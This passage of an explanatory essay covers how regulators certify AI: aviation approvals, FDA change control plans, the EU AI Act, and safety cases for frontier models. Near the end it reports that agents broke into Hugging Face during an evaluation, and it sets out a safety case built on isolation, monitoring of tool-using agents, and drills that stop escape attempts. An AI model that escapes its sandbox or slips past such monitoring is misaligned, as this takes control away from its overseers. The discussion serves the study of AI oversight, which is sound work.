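The FAA worries that the standard focuses on how developers build a model and includes too little about the finished model. The agency wants evidence about the deployed system's expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes, and the range of inputs the data cover. Formal proof is well suited to the sensitivity requirement, which resembles the local robustness that network verifiers already certify.

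One product shows what evidence the FAA accepts. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, developed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose a level D function, in which the pilot makes the decision, so that it and the FAA could work out what evidence to require without exposing flights to much risk. Collins submitted a description of the network's design and operating conditions, its training data and its test results. The FAA then agreed, in a document called an issue paper, on how such evidence could meet the existing rules. The agreement establishes what Collins has to show but does not approve the product.

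This network is also easier to specify than most because engineers can compare its recommendations with those of the algorithm it replaces. A pedestrian detector has no such reference algorithm.

In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois wrote that the first AI systems certified in Europe would probably be those that warn of runway overruns, followed by those that detect other aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's September paper lists guidance, research and proposed rules among its recent work, but no approved product. The binding rules are also unfinished. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that, as of September 2026, EASA had not yet responded to comments on its first proposal, and that a second proposal will adapt the rules to individual areas of aviation.

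### Whether aviation excludes general AI

EASA's June draft appears to exclude systems that are too general. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the draft covers only systems built for specific jobs, and that artificial general intelligence "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". The draft does cover large language models, but it strictly limits how critical their function may be. EASA could therefore approve a system for one job even if part of it is a model with very broad abilities.

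EASA assesses a function in a declared set of conditions. It suggests that authorities begin by asking applicants what task the system supports, which decisions it may influence and what it must not be used for. The draft treats the operational domain as a "proxy" for tracing outputs to requirements, so the evidence concerns behaviour within that domain.

The draft also covers systems that act without a person present, where a separate oversight system would do the work of an attentive human supervisor. The oversight system resembles the runtime monitors described earlier, but a monitor that checks a tank's water level has a much simpler specification than one that must detect whatever a good pilot would notice.

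Under another proposal, EASA could lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, but never where a failure could be catastrophic. This departs further from formal verification, which proves that a system meets its specification but doesn't account for overall safety improvements. For example, a collision warning system that misses one aircraft in a thousand violates the specification "warn of every aircraft", even if pilots without it would miss ten in a thousand.

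### Medicine approves some changes in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A model that improves with each new batch of data could need repeated reviews. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission.

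The FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), divides a plan into three parts:

1. The *description of modifications* lists the planned changes in enough detail for the manufacturer to test each one.
2. The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate the new version and release it. It fixes the acceptance criteria in advance.
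3. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change and considers how the changes affect one another.

The guidance covers both manual and automatic updates. The device must keep its intended use, and a manufacturer will generally need a new review to change the plan itself. The plan sets fixed rules for changing the device, much like the fixed checker in proof-carrying updates.

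The FDA had accepted such a plan before the law changed. In February 2020, it authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps users take ultrasound images of the heart, with a plan for future modifications.

Suppose a program finds fractures in X-rays, and its plan allows retraining on images from new scanners. Each new version must be tested on 500 X-rays that show fractures and were not used in its training. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share it detects must be at least 90%. One version finds 470 fractures, or 94%, and its interval starts at about 92%. If it also passes the plan's other tests, such as a limit on false alarms, the manufacturer can release it. A version that finds 455, or 91%, fails because its interval starts at about 88%.

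A gate like this has a constant error rate, so errors can accumulate as the manufacturer tests more versions. A version whose true detection rate for fractures is just under 90% has about a 2.5% chance of passing. If the manufacturer tested ten such versions, each on fresh images, the chance that at least one passed would be about 22%.

A criterion that only required each version to come within two percentage points of the previous one would be worse, because five updates could lower detection by ten points without breaking the plan. A fixed standard of 90% prevents this drift, as an invariant does, but the tests give only statistical evidence that a version meets it, and only for patients and scanners like those in the test set.

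### The AI Act and changes fixed in advance

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must put a high-risk AI system through a *conformity assessment*, a check against the Act's requirements, before placing it on the market. The system needs a new assessment if it undergoes a *substantial modification*. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which it was assessed.

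Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning after its release do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain the technical solutions that keep the system compliant.

Suppose a program ranks job applicants and adjusts its weights every week based on which applicants recruiters invite. The weekly updates need no new assessment if the provider has described this process and the limits on its effects. Later offering the program to banks for ranking loan applicants would change its purpose and therefore require a new assessment.

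The weekly updates can also reinforce the program's earlier preferences, because recruiters mostly see the applicants it already ranks highly, and the recruiters' choices then become training data. Article 15 requires providers to eliminate such feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible.

A provider can't list the weights a program will have next year, so the documentation has to describe a process or a set of limits. The Act does not require a proof that the updates will stay within those limits. For some small networks, the certified weight intervals of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues could provide such a proof.

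### General-purpose models and high-risk systems

The Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its use, either as a safety component of certain regulated products or in listed areas such as recruitment, education and credit. Breadth alone doesn't make a system high-risk. A *general-purpose AI model* is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. Providers don't need a certificate under the Act before releasing such a model, but they have continuing duties, such as documenting it for companies that build on it.

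The two categories can apply to the same product. If a company builds its recruitment program on a general-purpose model, the program is a high-risk system, and the model's provider has separate duties for the model.

Providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk* must also evaluate the model, including through adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. By that estimate, a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens crosses the threshold, at about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The threshold is based on the size of the training run, not on whether the model is Turing-complete.

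The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amendments to the Act and to the EU's basic aviation regulation. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the *National Law Review*, reports that the final amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties for high-risk systems will now begin later than the original Act planned, on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It is therefore not yet known how strictly authorities will read "determined in advance".

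Under Article 108 of the EU AI Act, the Act's requirements apply to aircraft through aviation law rather than directly. EASA wrote its first proposed rules on AI in response to those requirements.

### Evaluations and safety cases for frontier models

A frontier general model has no single intended purpose to test it against, so developers begin by testing for dangerous abilities, such as hacking. A model that breaks into a test system clearly has the ability, but one that doesn't may have failed only because the testers used poor instructions or too few attempts.

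OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for such abilities. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might meet the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and reduces the risks that the AI Act and a Californian law on frontier models cover. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, for some risks, to models it uses internally.

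A *safety case* combines such evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Industries such as nuclear power and railways already use safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Joshua Clymer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument that developers can make about an AI model: that it is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that it would behave well even if it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe.

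OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) extends safety cases to training. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, so a safety case that covered only a model's public release would not have applied to them. OpenAI reports strengthening several safeguards, including the isolation of research systems, the monitoring of models that use tools, and the rules for when staff must escalate a concern.

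A simple safety case for a training run could use these safeguards as follows:

| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Agents cannot reach outside networks | Inspection of the network; attempts by security testers to break out |
| Monitoring detects agents that try | Share of planted attempts that it detects |
| Staff stop the run before harm occurs | Timed drills |

Suppose isolation stops 99% of escape attempts, and monitoring and staff stop 95% of the rest. If the two safeguards fail independently, one attempt in 2,000 succeeds, and a run with 100 attempts has about a 5% chance of at least one success. The real figure could be much higher, because an agent that finds a gap in the isolation may use it repeatedly.

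Training also changes the model while the safety case is in force. Tests on today's version may be weak evidence about next week's, which could be better at escaping. A proof that the network has no outside connection would hold for every version, as long as the real equipment matched the proof's assumptions. Formal proof can therefore support one claim in a safety case, but the whole argument still depends on people's judgement.

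### How these divisions differ from the theoretical ones

| Rules | What matters most | Changes after approval or release |
|---|---|---|
| EASA and FAA, first approvals | Function, operating conditions and possible harm | No learning in operation; other changes need new analysis |
| FDA change control plans | Intended use and planned modifications | Allowed within the plan |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Intended purpose | New assessment only if the modification is substantial |
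| AI Act, general-purpose models | Breadth of tasks; training computation | Continuing duties instead of approval |
| Safety cases for frontier models | A particular training run or use | The argument has to cover them, or developers must revise it |

None of these rules depends on which functions a system can compute, which is one of the two ways Gumbau Mezquita defines narrow AI. His other sense, stasis, is closer to the FAA's category of "learned" AI. But he would count a network as unchanged if engineers moved it to a new processor and its outputs stayed the same. EASA requires an analysis even then, because someone has to establish that the outputs are the same.

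The FDA and the AI Act both allow approval to outlast changes in a system's behaviour. This does not refute Gumbau Mezquita's stasis claim, which is about persistent guarantees, because approval is only an official certificate. A regulator can accept a small risk of error at each update, monitor the device in use and withdraw it if it fails.

A system's breadth triggers the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models and is the reason EASA's draft excludes artificial general intelligence. The draft's method suggests that a system with no limits on its tasks would be hard to approve because its maker could not declare an operational domain or show that the data represent it. This would be an obstacle even if the system had fixed weights and a strict limit on its running time, which would make the halting problem irrelevant.
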